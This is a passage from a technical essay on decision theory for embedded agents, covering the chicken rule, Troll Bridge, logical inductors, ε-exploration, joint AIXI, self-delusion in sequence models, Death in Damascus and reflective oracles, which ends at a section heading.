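Vladimir Nesov proposed a more direct repair before anyone had settled on the best-first search. Before looking for amounts, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. People call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", because the agent threatens to contradict any proof that it won't take an action.

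Under the rule, a proof of $S$ no longer makes $S$ true, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove $S$. PA proves from the code of $U()$ that taking the ten yields 10. If PA also proved $S$, which implies that taking the ten yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would find that proof and take the ten, which yields 10, so $S$ would be false.

As long as PA proves only truths, it can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would respond to that proof by taking it. The agent therefore never has to carry out its threat. Nesov, in a discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), explains that an agent can decide to do the opposite of whatever it learns about itself. If it ever faced a proof of what it would do, doing the opposite would show that the situation wasn't real.

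Benson-Tilsen lists several objections to the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't extend easily to probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

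In the *Decision Theory* discussion, Garrabrant raises a further problem with the chicken rule, which was designed for agents that have access to every consequence of what they can prove. A theorem prover without that access might fail to prove "I take the five" but prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the spurious argument. The rule wouldn't be triggered, because it checks only for a specific sentence.

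A commenter in the same discussion suggested a gentler repair, in which the agent always assumes an infinitesimal chance that it will choose otherwise and never relies on a proof of what it will do. Garrabrant replied with a version of the five-and-ten problem in which a twin runs the same code and both get nothing if their choices differ. The agent may ignore a proof that it takes the five, but it can still prove that its twin takes the five, which makes the ten look worthless. Garrabrant assumes here that the agent takes the five when its proofs conflict. The commenter answered that the twin would have the same infinitesimal chance of deviating, so the agent couldn't prove that their choices match. Whether the repair works seems to depend on whether the designer applies it to everything in the world that resembles the agent.

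### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule leads to a problem of its own. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
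- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent doesn't cross

Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so it seems that the agent could cross and collect 10. The agent takes the action with the highest provable utility and avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Let $B$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

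1. Suppose PA proves $B$.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can prove that staying brings 0, so it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing brings +10 or 0.
4. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. If PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, it also proves that crossing brings +10, since anything follows from a false supposition.
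6. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when it finds such a proof. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
7. PA therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, which makes PA inconsistent.
8. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves $B$ and the agent crosses, the agent gets −10. This means that if PA proves $B$, then $B$ is true, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves $B$. The agent finds that proof, compares −10 with the 0 it gets for staying, and stays.

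The post left out steps 5 and 6, which readers filled in. One reader also found a possible flaw in the original argument, which supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition, a move that isn't valid in general. Supposing $\Box B$ first, as above, avoids this problem because the proof then uses Löb's theorem only after dropping both suppositions.

An agent could cross this bridge if it had the consistency of PA as an extra axiom. But the troll could then test the consistency of the stronger theory, which the agent can't prove either.

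### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Demski objects that the purely proof-based agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should arguably be unsure. He doesn't blame the agent for staying, since it acts only on what it can prove, and by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that its logic is consistent.

Some readers saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which means that it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Others pointed out that an observer who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion. One of these readers argued that an agent that is still deciding would be wrong to draw the same conclusion.

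Demski first compared the agent to a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move would fail. After some discussion, Demski conceded that it can make sense to treat a strange move as evidence about one's skill. A player who has made several bad moves today may have reason to avoid a difficult plan. But he still thought it was crazy to call a move dumb only because bad moves would follow it, while expecting those bad moves only because the move is dumb.

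For that reason, Demski puts more weight on a version with probabilities. The agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, which is the chicken rule, and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

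Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Crossing then has an expected utility of −10 and staying has 0, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing brings −10 would therefore be correct, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and stays.

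This agent should be able to take a calculated risk. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of crossing for a dumb reason, crossing would be worth about 9.99998. But that estimate makes no difference, because the agent is certain of whatever its logic proves. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001. The case against the agent is much stronger in this version, because the agent turns down a gain of 10 based on an argument that is sound only because the agent accepts it.

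The result resembles the kitten problem, in which an EDT agent won't pet a kitten because petting is a sign of infection. Here, the agent won't cross because crossing is a sign that PA is inconsistent. Demski thinks the two cases are alike because proof-based agents and EDT agents both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory have told him that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it can control whether PA is consistent, in which case its reasoning isn't bad and the problem is unfair. He agrees that the dispute depends on whether this belief makes sense.

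Another complaint is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. For example, the derivation above fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replies that the troll can instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled PA, but it still rejects crossing because crossing would show that something was wrong with it. He also finds it worrying that whether an agent reasons sensibly depends on its default action.

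Without some form of the chicken rule, an agent can prove that it won't take a good action and then reject the action because of that proof. The rule prevents this, but it means the agent could act for a dumb reason, which the troll can punish. Demski considers such spurious proofs much more common than trolls, so he doesn't recommend simply dropping the rule. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard to require any agent to solve.

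### Agents with limited time

Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but a real agent can search for only a limited time. A reader of *Troll Bridge* thought this limit might let the agent avoid the failure. If $\Box$ means "provable in PA", a limited agent might cross because it hasn't found the proof that crossing is bad. If $\Box$ instead means "provable within the agent's limit", only finitely many statements are provable, and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

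Critch proved a version that does. Write $\Box_k P$ for "PA proves $P$ in at most $k$ characters". Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, such as the limit on an agent's search, and let $f$ be a function that grows fast enough. If PA proves

$$\text{for all } k,\quad \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k),$$

then there is some number $\hat{k}$ such that PA proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above $\hat{k}$. So when the limit is large enough, short self-fulfilling proofs work much like unlimited ones.

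Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma (the earlier game in which two programs each cooperate or defect) and can read its opponent's code. It searches for a proof, up to $k$ characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough. A short enough proof that they cooperate would lead them to cooperate, so by the bounded theorem they do. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

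The proof that leads FairBot to cooperate comes true because FairBot finds it, just like the proof that leads the other agent to take the five. Banning all self-fulfilling proofs would therefore also prevent this kind of cooperation.

The bounded theorem doesn't show that every limited agent will fail. Demski, who refers readers to Critch's paper, says the argument needs extra assumptions because a limited search may not find the right proof. But there is little reason to rely on a time limit for protection. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the original puzzle without the bridge and includes an agent that considers only proofs up to length $n$. The harmful proof is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of $n$. A proof that the risky action pays off must be longer than $n$, since the agent would take the action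 if it found such a proof within its limit. Giving the agent more time therefore makes the harmful proof easier to reach and raises the minimum length of the favourable one.

Another suggestion was that the agent stop thinking once it noticed that further thought would be harmful. Demski objects that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its thinking is least reliable. An agent that wrongly decided some line of thought was harmful would also have no way to correct itself.

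### Cutting the link between the choice and the proof

The argument in Troll Bridge goes from an action back to its cause. If the agent crosses, its search must have found a proof, so its logic must be inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* points out that this is valid logic but isn't what people mean when they imagine taking an action. CDT avoids such reasoning by cutting the links between an action and its causes, but according to the post, nobody yet has a good equivalent for logical facts.

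One possible fix is for the agent to ask what $U()$ would return if a different program that only crosses stood in its place, rather than suppose that its own program crosses. Benson-Tilsen notes that this evaluates actions correctly when the outcome depends only on the action. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that always takes the ten gets 10, and the agent doesn't have to suppose anything that contradicts what it knows about itself. In Troll Bridge, the replacement doesn't affect whether PA is consistent, so an agent that could weigh risks would cross.

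The drawback is that the agent no longer accounts for what its choice implies about its copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. It first looks for a proof that some action yields a payoff of 3, which would require it to defect while its copy cooperates, and finds none. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, because its copy must do the same, and it cooperates. If it changed only its own action and held its copy's fixed, it would defect, as a CDT agent does.

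For this reason, critics say that such repairs amount to CDT. Garrabrant made a similar point about giving an agent private random bits that affect nothing else in the world. The agent could learn what each action leads to by considering the cases where the bits determined its action, but the designer would have built in a causal separation between the agent and its environment. Someone who already accepts CDT can reasonably accept that separation. Slepnev's agent was supposed to make it unnecessary by using proofs to find every place where the world depends on the agent's program.

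Demski would instead let the agent learn from experience what its actions lead to. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could expect to cross the next one safely, even if its logic implied otherwise. A critic objected that the agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski accepts that the agent must do this to cross, because an agent whose expectations always follow its logic will find the proof and not cross.

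## Learning what untried actions would bring

An agent that learns from experience sees the results only of the actions it takes. If it always takes the action that looks best, it may never correct an estimate that is too low, because that estimate can keep it from trying the action. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day without knowing what the bills are worth, and updates its estimates from what it receives. If it starts by valuing the ten at $20, it takes the ten, receives $10 and lowers its estimate. If it instead starts by valuing the ten at $2 and the five at $5, it takes the five, receives $5 and learns nothing about the ten. It therefore keeps taking the five every day and valuing the ten at $2.

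An agent with no initial opinion can end up in the same position through bad luck. Suppose one slot machine always pays $5, while another pays $20 or nothing with equal probability. The agent tries each machine once and from then on plays whichever has paid more on average. Half of the time, the second machine pays nothing on its first play, and the agent never plays it again, even though it pays an average of $10 a play.

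### Bets that nobody settles

An agent that reasons about its own program needs probabilities for mathematical facts, because what the program returns is a mathematical fact. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements such as "this program returns 5" before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as it computes more. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, who introduced logical inductors in 2016, built theirs like a prediction market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price of a contract serves as the statement's probability. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

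In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to face the five-and-ten problem again and again. The five has a utility of 0.5 and the ten has a utility of 1. In round $n$, the agent's action is

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $E_n$ is the expected utility according to the inductor's current prices. One would hope that the agent learns to take the ten. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors it settles on the five.

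His construction starts with one trader that owns most of the money in the market. This trader buys conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition turns out false, so that everyone gets their stake back. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The trader bets that the utility is about 0.5 if the agent takes the five and about 0 if it takes the ten. No other trader can afford to move these prices much.
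2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five.
3. The bet about the five was accurate, so the trader loses nothing on it.
4. The bet about the ten is void, so the trader gets its stake back.
5. The trader starts the next round as rich as before and makes the same bets.

A trader that knew the true value of the ten could bet against the rich trader, but that bet would also be void, so no trader can profit by correcting the price. The definition of a logical inductor allows this error because it only rules out errors that a trader could profit from.

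A reader asked whether this rich trader represents the general difficulty or is an odd special case. The respondent said that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to look at worst cases, and expected such problems to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question. Another reader pointed out that in this example the inductor will value the ten correctly if it gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved, because the payoff follows from the code of $U()$. But the example is meant to stand in for harder problems, where the agent can't prove what its actions bring and has to generalise from experience.

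The first reader also suggested having the agent always expect to take each action with at least some small probability. This wouldn't cost the rich trader anything, since it loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen describes another scheme, which trains traders to predict what each action would bring. He calls it a natural baseline and thinks it probably has the same problem.

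### Exploring at random

The usual remedy is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability ε. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an action whenever the inductor gives that action a probability below ε, and otherwise compares expected utilities as before. This resembles the chicken rule for proof-based agents. Exploration makes the agent sometimes take the ten, and each time it does, the rich trader loses money on its false bet. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

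Exploration can even help with a choice that the agent faces only once. A commenter on the forum post *Musings on Exploration* (2018) explained that most of the relevant exploration happens in similar but simpler agents. An agent with a large brain can simulate an agent with a slightly smaller brain facing the same two bills, and so learn what taking each bill leads to.

The obvious problem with ε-exploration is that it can lead the agent to take disastrous actions. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's source code with random bits. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking such an action at each decision has a 63% chance of taking it within 1,000 decisions and a 99% chance within 5,000. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that if there were a button that destroyed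 the world, the agent would eventually press it.

Making ε smaller delays the disaster but makes the estimates less reliable. The agent finds the value of an action by dividing by the probability of taking it, which magnifies any error in the number being divided. Suppose the agent takes the ten with a probability of 0.001 and always gets $10 when it does. The probability that it takes the ten and gets $10 is then also 0.001. If the agent mistakenly puts this at 0.0004, an error of only 0.0006, it values the ten at (0.0004 / 0.001) × $10 = $4 and prefers the five.

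Both posts favor agents that explore only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by exploring. Suppose an agent will choose between the two bills once a day for 1,000 days, and thinks the ten has a 10% chance of being worth $10 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Its estimate for the ten is $1, so an agent that considers only today takes the five. Trying the ten once would cost $4 on average, but it has a 10% chance of earning the agent an extra $5 on each of the remaining 999 days, which is worth about $500 on average. An agent that plans ahead therefore tries the ten, without any rule that forces it to explore. AIXI explores in this way.

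Such an agent can still be too pessimistic to experiment. *Musings on Exploration* cites a result by Leike and Hutter in which AIXI initially gives a high probability to a world where it goes to hell unless it performs one particular sequence of actions. AIXI performs that sequence and never finds out whether the belief was true. The post proposes avoiding this by having the agent defer to a human when it suspects a trap, meaning an action whose harm it can't undo. It also argues that most imaginary traps can be ruled out without trying them. For example, an agent could learn about the danger of a full nuclear launch from small tests in uninhabited areas.

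A commenter replied that there won't always be such evidence, and that what counts as a trap depends on how one describes the uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with 70% probability and to hell otherwise, while action B gives even odds. Someone who treats these as the basic probabilities picks A, but someone who thinks the outcome of A is already determined, and doesn't know what it is, faces a possible trap. The commenter concluded that designers can't expect an agent to avoid every trap, but can aim for one that does as well as possible according to their own beliefs. He also defended explicit exploration because working out the ideal amount of experimentation usually takes far too much computation.

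### When an explored action differs from a chosen one

ε-exploration has a second fault, which Garrabrant considers more serious. The agent can take the five because it looks best or because the exploration rule told it to, and these may have different consequences. In particular, others may be able to predict a deliberate choice but not a random one.

He illustrates this with a variant in which the agent also receives up to $100 depending on how strongly the inductor expects it to take the five. If $P_n(A_n = 5)$ is the probability the inductor gives to that choice, then, leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's utility is

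$$U_n = A_n + 100 \times P_n(A_n = 5).$$

Suppose ε is 1%. The inductor can predict how often the agent takes each bill but not in which rounds the agent will explore, so its forecast is the same whether or not the agent explores.

| Agent usually takes | Payment for the forecast | Total for taking the five | Total for taking the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| the ten | $1 | $6 | $11 |

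In both rows, the agent finds that taking the ten brings $5 more, so it learns to take the ten almost always. It receives $11 in most rounds, whereas an agent that usually took the five would receive $104.

Whether this is a mistake depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem. A defender of CDT would say that the forecast is already fixed when the agent chooses, so the ten is $5 better. But Garrabrant's agent conditions on its actions, as EDT requires, and EDT was supposed to take such forecasts into account. Random exploration prevents this because, like random assignment in a medical trial, it breaks the link between an action and its usual causes, so the agent observes only the action's effects. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning, where agents that learn the values of actions can settle only on a policy whose chosen actions are optimal given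 that policy.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma when the agent plays against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating and get 2 each. When the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't predict this and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1.

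If the predictor in the variant with the $100 payment could foresee the random choices, exploring the five would bring $105 and exploring the ten only $10, so the agent would learn that the five brings more. But no amount of exploration is enough if the payment depends on what the agent would have done after seeing something else. In Garrabrant's example, the agent sees a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent receives up to $100, according to how strongly the predictor expects it to take the five when the bit is 0.

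An agent that sees a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done after a 0, and an agent that sees a 0 gets no payment for the forecast. The agent therefore takes the ten in both cases and averages $10. If it took the five after a 0 and the ten after a 1, it would receive $5 half of the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. An agent could find this policy by evaluating whole policies using the beliefs it had before it saw the bit. Garrabrant says nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs have no fixed starting point to return to.

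### A troll that punishes exploration

Troll Bridge also has a version for agents that explore, in which the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. In *Musings on Exploration*, the payoffs are 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying, and 0 for crossing when the bridge blows up. An agent that initially values crossing at 0.3 prefers to stay, so it crosses only when exploring and gets 0 every time. Its estimate falls towards 0, although it would get 1 if it crossed on purpose.

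The post argues that this isn't a good objection to exploration rules, because a troll could defeat almost any learner in a similar way. Some learners add a bonus to the value of actions they know little about, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing exceeds some threshold. A troll could also blow it up when a human thinks "I feel like doing something unusual". All these trolls attack the ability to run experiments, which is how agents learn about cause and effect. According to the post, it is unreasonable to expect good results from an agent without that ability.

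The post made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to how probable it is and then acts as if that hypothesis were true. The agent has no separate exploration rule for the troll to detect. A commenter objected that the agent still randomises, and the author conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

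Demski agrees that the exploration version is unfair, but thinks it is less serious than the original problem. An agent that initially values crossing at 0.8 crosses on purpose, gets 1, and keeps crossing. Only agents that start out pessimistic therefore fail in the exploration version, while the agent in the original argument refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs.

One could make the troll stricter, so that it also punishes crossing by any agent without a record of safe crossings. No agent could build such a record, so all of them would fail. But unlike in the original problem, the agent doesn't seem foolish, because it has no way to cross safely.

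### When the agent's own actions are part of the data

AIXI updates its beliefs about the world only on what it observes. Joint AIXI also updates on its own actions, and this can produce false beliefs about untried actions even when the agent starts out fairly optimistic about them. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about itself and the two bills:

- *Hypothesis 1* (initial probability 40%): the agent takes the five 99% of the time, and the ten is worthless.
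- *Hypothesis 2* (initial probability 60%): the agent takes each bill half of the time, and the ten is worth $10.

Under both hypotheses, the five is worth $5. Suppose someone else controls the first ten choices and takes the five every time. An agent that updates only on what it receives has learned nothing that favours either hypothesis. It values the ten at 0.6 × $10 = $6, takes it and discovers that hypothesis 2 is right. An agent that also updates on the actions gives hypothesis 1 a probability of over 99.8%, because ten fives in a row are far more likely under that hypothesis. Taking the ten would be some evidence for hypothesis 2, but only enough to raise the ten's value to about 75 cents. The agent therefore takes the five, which makes it even more confident in hypothesis 1.

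Wyeth and Hutter study a worst case of this kind, in which an adversary chooses all the actions. They do so because joint AIXI's model can't be relied on to predict the agent's own choices, which are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe. To prove that joint AIXI can fail even when the reward always copies the action, they adapt an earlier theorem about sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before.

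Their proof that rescaling the probabilities fixes the failure in deterministic environments also comes from that earlier work. The probabilities fall short of 1 because some programs in the model stop producing output. The proof covers only predictions about the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent correctly values the actions it doesn't take.

Wyeth and Hutter would also like a proof that joint AIXI learns quickly, as AIXI does. They mention a mixture that might avoid the problem by weighting each hypothesis's predictions about the environment only by how well they predicted the observations, given the actions. In the example above, the ten fives would leave the two hypotheses at 40% and 60%. They show that this mixture gives every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either AIXI's model or joint AIXI's model gives it.

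Self-AIXI avoids the problem because its actions change only its beliefs about itself. Its designers showed that, under certain assumptions, it eventually plans as well as AIXI. One assumption is that its actual policy is among the policies it considers possible. The designers didn't show how to satisfy this assumption, but Meulemans and colleagues have since done so with reflective oracles, as has a separate group.

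### Embedded Bayesian agents

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose also update on their own actions. Their hypotheses are universes, each of which describes both the agent and everything around it, and $\rho$ averages the predictions of these universes according to their current probabilities. To choose a policy, the agent needs to extract a model of the environment from $\rho$. It keeps the predictions $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ about what follows each action, and replaces the self-model $\rho(a \mid h)$ with a candidate policy $\pi$. Call the result $\rho^\pi$. An embedded best response is a policy that satisfies

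$$\pi^* \in \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; V_{\rho^\pi}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h,$$

where $V$ is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent thus ignores its forecast of its own behaviour when it compares policies. Its actions still affect its predictions, because each action it considers changes the probabilities of the universes it might be in.

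The definition requires a prediction for every action, including actions the agent never takes. To ensure that all the conditional probabilities are defined, the paper assumes a "grain of uncertainty", which means that $\rho$ gives a positive probability to every history and every next action. This assumption holds if the agent considers one universe in which everything happens at random.

This assumption gives each action a number, but that number can be wrong. Suppose that every universe except the random one implies that the agent will take the five. To evaluate taking the ten, the agent must then assume that it lives in the random universe, where taking the ten is as likely to bring nothing as to bring $10. As in the cosmic-ray example, the agent would judge the ten by what it brings in a strange world where the agent takes it.

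The paper's convergence theorem needs a stronger condition, called the grain-of-truth property. Let $\tau(h)$ be the true probability of a history $h$, given how the agent and the rest of the universe really behave. The condition is that there is some constant $C > 0$ for which

$$\rho(h) \geq C\,\tau(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

If an agent gives the true universe any positive probability at the start, its predictions about both itself and its surroundings converge to the true probabilities. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. Adding the agent's current policy to its list of hypotheses changes its beliefs, which may change its policy, and the new policy may be missing from the list.

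Even when the condition holds, the predictions become accurate only for histories that actually occur. To explain the consequences, Meulemans and colleagues review results by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer about agents that don't model themselves. In repeated games where these agents see each other's moves and know their own payoffs, false beliefs about situations that never arise do little harm. The agents end up behaving almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies.

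This result fails in more general environments, where agents also have to learn the rewards. An agent convinced that any departure from its current policy would be catastrophic will never depart from it, so it never sees evidence against the belief and can keep a poor policy forever. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is in this position, since its false belief is about the reward for taking the ten.

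### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

Meulemans and colleagues could have had their agents treat actions as interventions, as CDT does, by updating the probabilities of universes only on observations. They chose to condition on actions partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effects of interventions. An earlier DeepMind paper, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), recommended that models of this kind treat their actions as interventions. It analysed what happens when a model learns to predict an expert's actions and then uses those predictions to act.

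Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many such episodes, without being told where the prize was. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Now the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and treats this choice like the expert's. Since the expert only opens box 1 when the prize is there, the model becomes certain that it will find the prize. The true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model has taken its own guess as evidence about the world. If $\theta$ is the box with the prize and $a$ is the box the model opens, conditioning gives $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$, while treating the action as an intervention gives

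$$P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The difference also matters after the model opens the box. If a model that intervened finds a frog in box 1, it concludes that the prize is in box 2. A model that conditioned gave that observation a probability of 0, so updating on it requires dividing 0 by 0.

Intervening correctly requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the model would be right to expect the prize there, but the same data could have come from an expert who already knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues show that a system can learn when to condition and when to intervene if its training signals distinguish the two cases. They also point out that the delusion disappears if the model can see whatever the expert saw. A model that knows where the prize is learns nothing about its location from its own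 choice, so conditioning and intervening give the same result.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Conditioning misleads the model because its predictions describe an expert who knew where the prize was, and the model lacks that information. If the model instead predicted its own blind choices, those choices would be no evidence about what the boxes contain, and conditioning would also give 1/2. The grain-of-truth property is meant to ensure that an agent eventually predicts its own behaviour correctly. The model in the box example lacks this property because it assigns probability 0 to opening box 1 and finding a frog, which happens a quarter of the time.

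## Problems in which the best action depends on the one predicted

An agent can predict its own behaviour correctly and still have trouble choosing, because in some problems the prediction determines which action is best. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces to a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the same city as Death. Death, who predicts people well, has already picked the city where he expects the man to be.

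Let escaping be worth 10 and dying 0. If the man expects to stay in Damascus, Death is probably there too, so Aleppo is better. If he expects to flee to Aleppo, Damascus is better for the same reason.

Suppose the man predicts that he will stay in Damascus with probability $p$, and Death, who knows $p$, goes there with the same probability. Staying is worth $10(1-p)$ and fleeing is worth $10p$. If $p$ is 0.49, staying is worth 5.1 and fleeing 4.9, so an argmax agent stays for certain. If $p$ is 0.51, it flees for certain. The agent's probability of staying jumps from 1 to 0 as $p$ crosses 1/2, and it doesn't equal $p$ on either side. At 1/2, staying and fleeing are worth the same, but a program that always breaks ties the same way still goes to one city for certain, so the prediction is false.

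A prediction that leads the agent to act just as predicted is a fixed point, meaning an input that a function returns unchanged. If the agent must pick one city outright, no prediction is a fixed point, because the best response jumps from one city to the other at 1/2. Letting the agent randomize makes 1/2 a fixed point, since the cities tie at that prediction and every probability between 0 and 1 is a best response to it, including 1/2 itself. An agent that picks its city by a fair coin escapes half of the time and averages 5, while one that Death can predict with certainty gets 0.

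Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this. Suppose there are finitely many actions and three conditions hold. First, any mixture of two policies is also a policy. Second, any mixture of two best responses to a prediction is also a best response to it. Third, if a sequence of predictions approaches a limit, and best responses to them approach a limit too, the second limit is a best response to the first. Under these assumptions, some policy is a best response to the prediction that the agent will follow it.

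Mixing helps only if Death can't foresee the coin. The forum post *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a problem where the predictor foresees everything. An agent may take one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $1,000 in the box the agent won't take. One box is shiny and worth an extra $10. An argmax agent that can check afterwards what each box would have brought keeps finding that the other one was better. It ends up taking the shiny box 50.5% of the time. At that rate it values each box at $505, but it averages only about $5, because the box it takes never contains the $1,000.

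The agent's estimates are too high because it imagines changing its choice without changing the prediction. The post calls this problem unfair, since the predictor targets one decision procedure, and an agent with a different procedure could collect the $1,000. If the predictor instead predicts whichever agent is choosing, no agent can get more than $10.

### An oracle that answers at random

An agent that needs to randomize its actions also has to find the right probabilities. It can't find them by running its own program, because the program would run itself again and never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same difficulty in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player simulates the other's code, both programs loop forever.

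Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is a reflective oracle, the idealised device that Meulemans and colleagues later used for their embedded agents. It answers questions of the form "does program $M$ return 1 with probability above $p$?", where $M$ may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$, answers no if it is below $p$, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, although no computer could implement it in full.

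The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with a probability above 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it answers yes half of the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

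An argmax agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs to ask only one question. Scale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of the two actions. The agent asks about a program $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2},$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. If the oracle answers yes, the agent takes action 1, and otherwise it takes action 0.

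In Death in Damascus, let action 1 be fleeing to Aleppo, let escape be worth 1, and let $q$ be the probability that the agent flees. Fleeing is then worth $1-q$ and staying is worth $q$, so $E$ returns 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the agent would always flee, so $q$ would be 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the agent would never flee, so $q$ would be 0. Only $q = 1/2$ is therefore consistent. The agent still takes the better action whenever there is one, and its randomness comes entirely from how the oracle answers a tied question.

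When several agents of this kind interact, they play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. An agent can therefore end up in a bad equilibrium because of the oracle it happens to have.

### What learners settle on

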